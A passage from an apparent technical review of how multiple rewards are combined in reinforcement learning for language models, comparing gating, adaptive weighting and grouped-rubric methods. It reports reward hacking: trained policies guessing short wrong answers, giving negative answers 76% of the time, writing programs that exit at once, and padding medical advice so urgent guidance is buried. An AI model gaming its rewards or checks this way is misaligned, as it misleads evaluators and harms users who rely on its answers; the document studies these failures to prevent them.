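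For two pass-or-fail rewards, the minimum and the product are the same rule. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum or the product, because under those rules a short wrong answer earns no more than a long wrong one. The difference in the formula is then zero, so guessing scores the same as working through the problem. Yet the minimum did no better than the sum in this experiment.

The incentive can't fully explain this failure either. The minimum rewards only attempts that are both correct and short, yet the policy trained with it produced fewer of those (20.5%) than the policy trained with Trust-Anchored Gating (33.2%). Training with the minimum probably got stuck. The untrained model almost never wrote a short correct answer, so many of the first rewarded attempts may have been lucky guesses. Training would then have reinforced guessing over long correct solutions, which received no reward.

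A second auxiliary reward, for giving a negative number as the final answer, shows a different problem with the minimum. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. On the others, no response can satisfy both criteria, so the minimum doesn't discourage a wrong negative answer. After training, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers 76% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 5.1%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not do this, but its pass@4 reached only 38.7%, compared with 48.1% when it was trained on correctness alone.

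The log-sigmoid sum that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used for helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't help here, because with pass-or-fail rewards it gives GRPO exactly the same advantages as the plain sum.

The short response limit may have worsened the collapse. Qwen3-4B could write at most 512 tokens and averaged 497 before training, so many of its early solutions were probably cut off. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a limit of 4,096 tokens, adding the brevity reward lowered final accuracy only from 70.8% to 57.9%. Adding the reward for negative answers still lowered it to 4.4%.

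### Trust-Anchored Gating

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is conditional credit. Trust-Anchored Gating chooses one reward as the anchor and counts the others only when an attempt earns it. With one auxiliary reward, the formula is

primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. In the earlier example, guessing now earns 0.10 on average and working about 0.51. The paper proves that training then converges on working from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and working sometimes earns the primary reward alone.

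On Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 58.1% with this rule and 22.0% with the sum. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the rule made responses 44% shorter but lowered pass@4 by about five points. In programming, the same model trained with the sum learned to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 10.8%. With gating, pass@4 was 58.5%, close to the 59.3% for correctness alone.

The method can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains the starting model on each reward separately for 300 updates, measures how far each resulting policy has drifted, and picks the reward that caused the least drift. The idea is that an exploitable reward pulls the policy toward text the starting model would almost never write. The method picked correctness in every experiment, and the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness did.

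I would not rely on this test for rewards that carry little information. If every attempt passes a check, the check gives GRPO no training signal and the policy doesn't drift, so a useless check would become the anchor. Li and colleagues warn that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. In mathematics and programming, a designer already knows that correctness comes first and can skip the test.

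### Weights that change during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse with three rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Under equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2, while a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long earns 1. Between updates 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 as accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Qwen3-4B's average score on three sets of mathematics problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

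Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two raised the average only to 45.9%. At those weights, the tidy wrong answer and the untidy correct one still get the same score.

Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training instead of using a gate. A reward gains weight if it lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. This resembles a soft minimum, except that it compares averages over many attempts instead of scores within one attempt. The method raised average accuracy to 60.7%, while compliance with the format fell from 94% to 70%. It needs no primary reward, but it could give more weight to a faulty score that stays low because no good answer can satisfy it. They note that the method does not validate the rewards themselves.

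### Checklists for medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reported what happens when a policy can make up for one serious omission with many easy additions. The team trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. They used a model to check each response against a list of criteria, then added the weighted results.

Coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

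The team had measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Its proposed fix, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and triggers no failure condition, such as giving advice that delays urgent care. The total reward is the sum of the weights earned.

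Within a group, how much reward a criterion adds depends on the other criteria, as a step's contribution depends on the other steps when scores are multiplied. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group it has nearly satisfied.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
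| Same wording, but all criteria in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the rule for combining them was part of the problem. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. The gate need not be strict, because partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. This suggests that the main benefit came from no longer rewarding each small item separately.

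ProRubric also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds its groups' scores together, so extra material can earn reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In creative and other writing, however, adding scores raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### A gate over successive steps

*VeriGate* provides the most direct evidence for step scores. Its gate counts step scores only when every attempt in a group fails, which is the opposite of how Trust-Anchored Gating works. The table shows accuracy for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

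| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Sum of later step scores | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Sum of later step scores, with the gate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

On GSM8K, switching from the product to the sum changed accuracy by 36.5 points without the gate and by 1.1 points with it. The gate therefore mattered more than the rule for combining the steps. Most of its benefit on GSM8K and MATH-500 came from preventing damage, since the gated versions scored about the same as training on final answers only. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, there was little damage to prevent, and even the ungated product reached 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.3% for training on final answers only.

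### When no attempt passes

A gate on the final answer removes the step scores on problems the policy can't yet solve, where they could be most useful. All eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance of being right, and 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Before training, the smaller policy in the *VeriGate* experiments earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One epoch of training on final answers lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

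Strict grouping has the same drawback. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, every attempt received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of attempts.

One fix is to leave part of the reward outside the gate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistakes in an agent's work. For a failed attempt, it multiplies the share of sound steps that the model doesn't flag by the share of bad steps that it does. This product is zero if the model flags no bad steps, so the method gives it a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for correctly judging whether the whole attempt failed. The model can earn the 0.3 before it learns to locate mistakes.

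Another repair is to open the gate gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026) multiplies the auxiliary rewards by a number that rises with the answer's score. The multiplier is 0.05 for a score of 0.1, 0.31 for a score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect score. This helps only if answers can receive partial credit, because with a check that gives only 0 or 1, the multiplier acts as an ordinary gate.

### When the gate is wrong

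Errors in a gate do more harm than errors in a score that makes up a small part of the reward, because a wrongful rejection erases everything the attempt earned and a wrongful pass lets every other score count. If any step can veto a solution, long solutions are as vulnerable to false alarms as they are under the minimum. If only one designated step can veto it, the veto depends on a single check.

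The risk is greater when the correct answer is unknown. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses agreement with the most common answer as its gate, which it describes as a pseudo-label that does not guarantee correctness. An attempt earns 1 if it agrees and −1 if it does not, and the auxiliary score can change the reward by at most 0.05. The auxiliary score is therefore too small to override the majority answer, which protects against a poor score but leaves a wrong majority uncorrected even when the score is good.

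The limit protects less when all the attempts reach the same answer, because GRPO then scales the small differences in auxiliary score up to full size. Training can improve how the policy reaches the answer if it is right, but if it is wrong, training reinforces the wrong attempts with the highest auxiliary scores.
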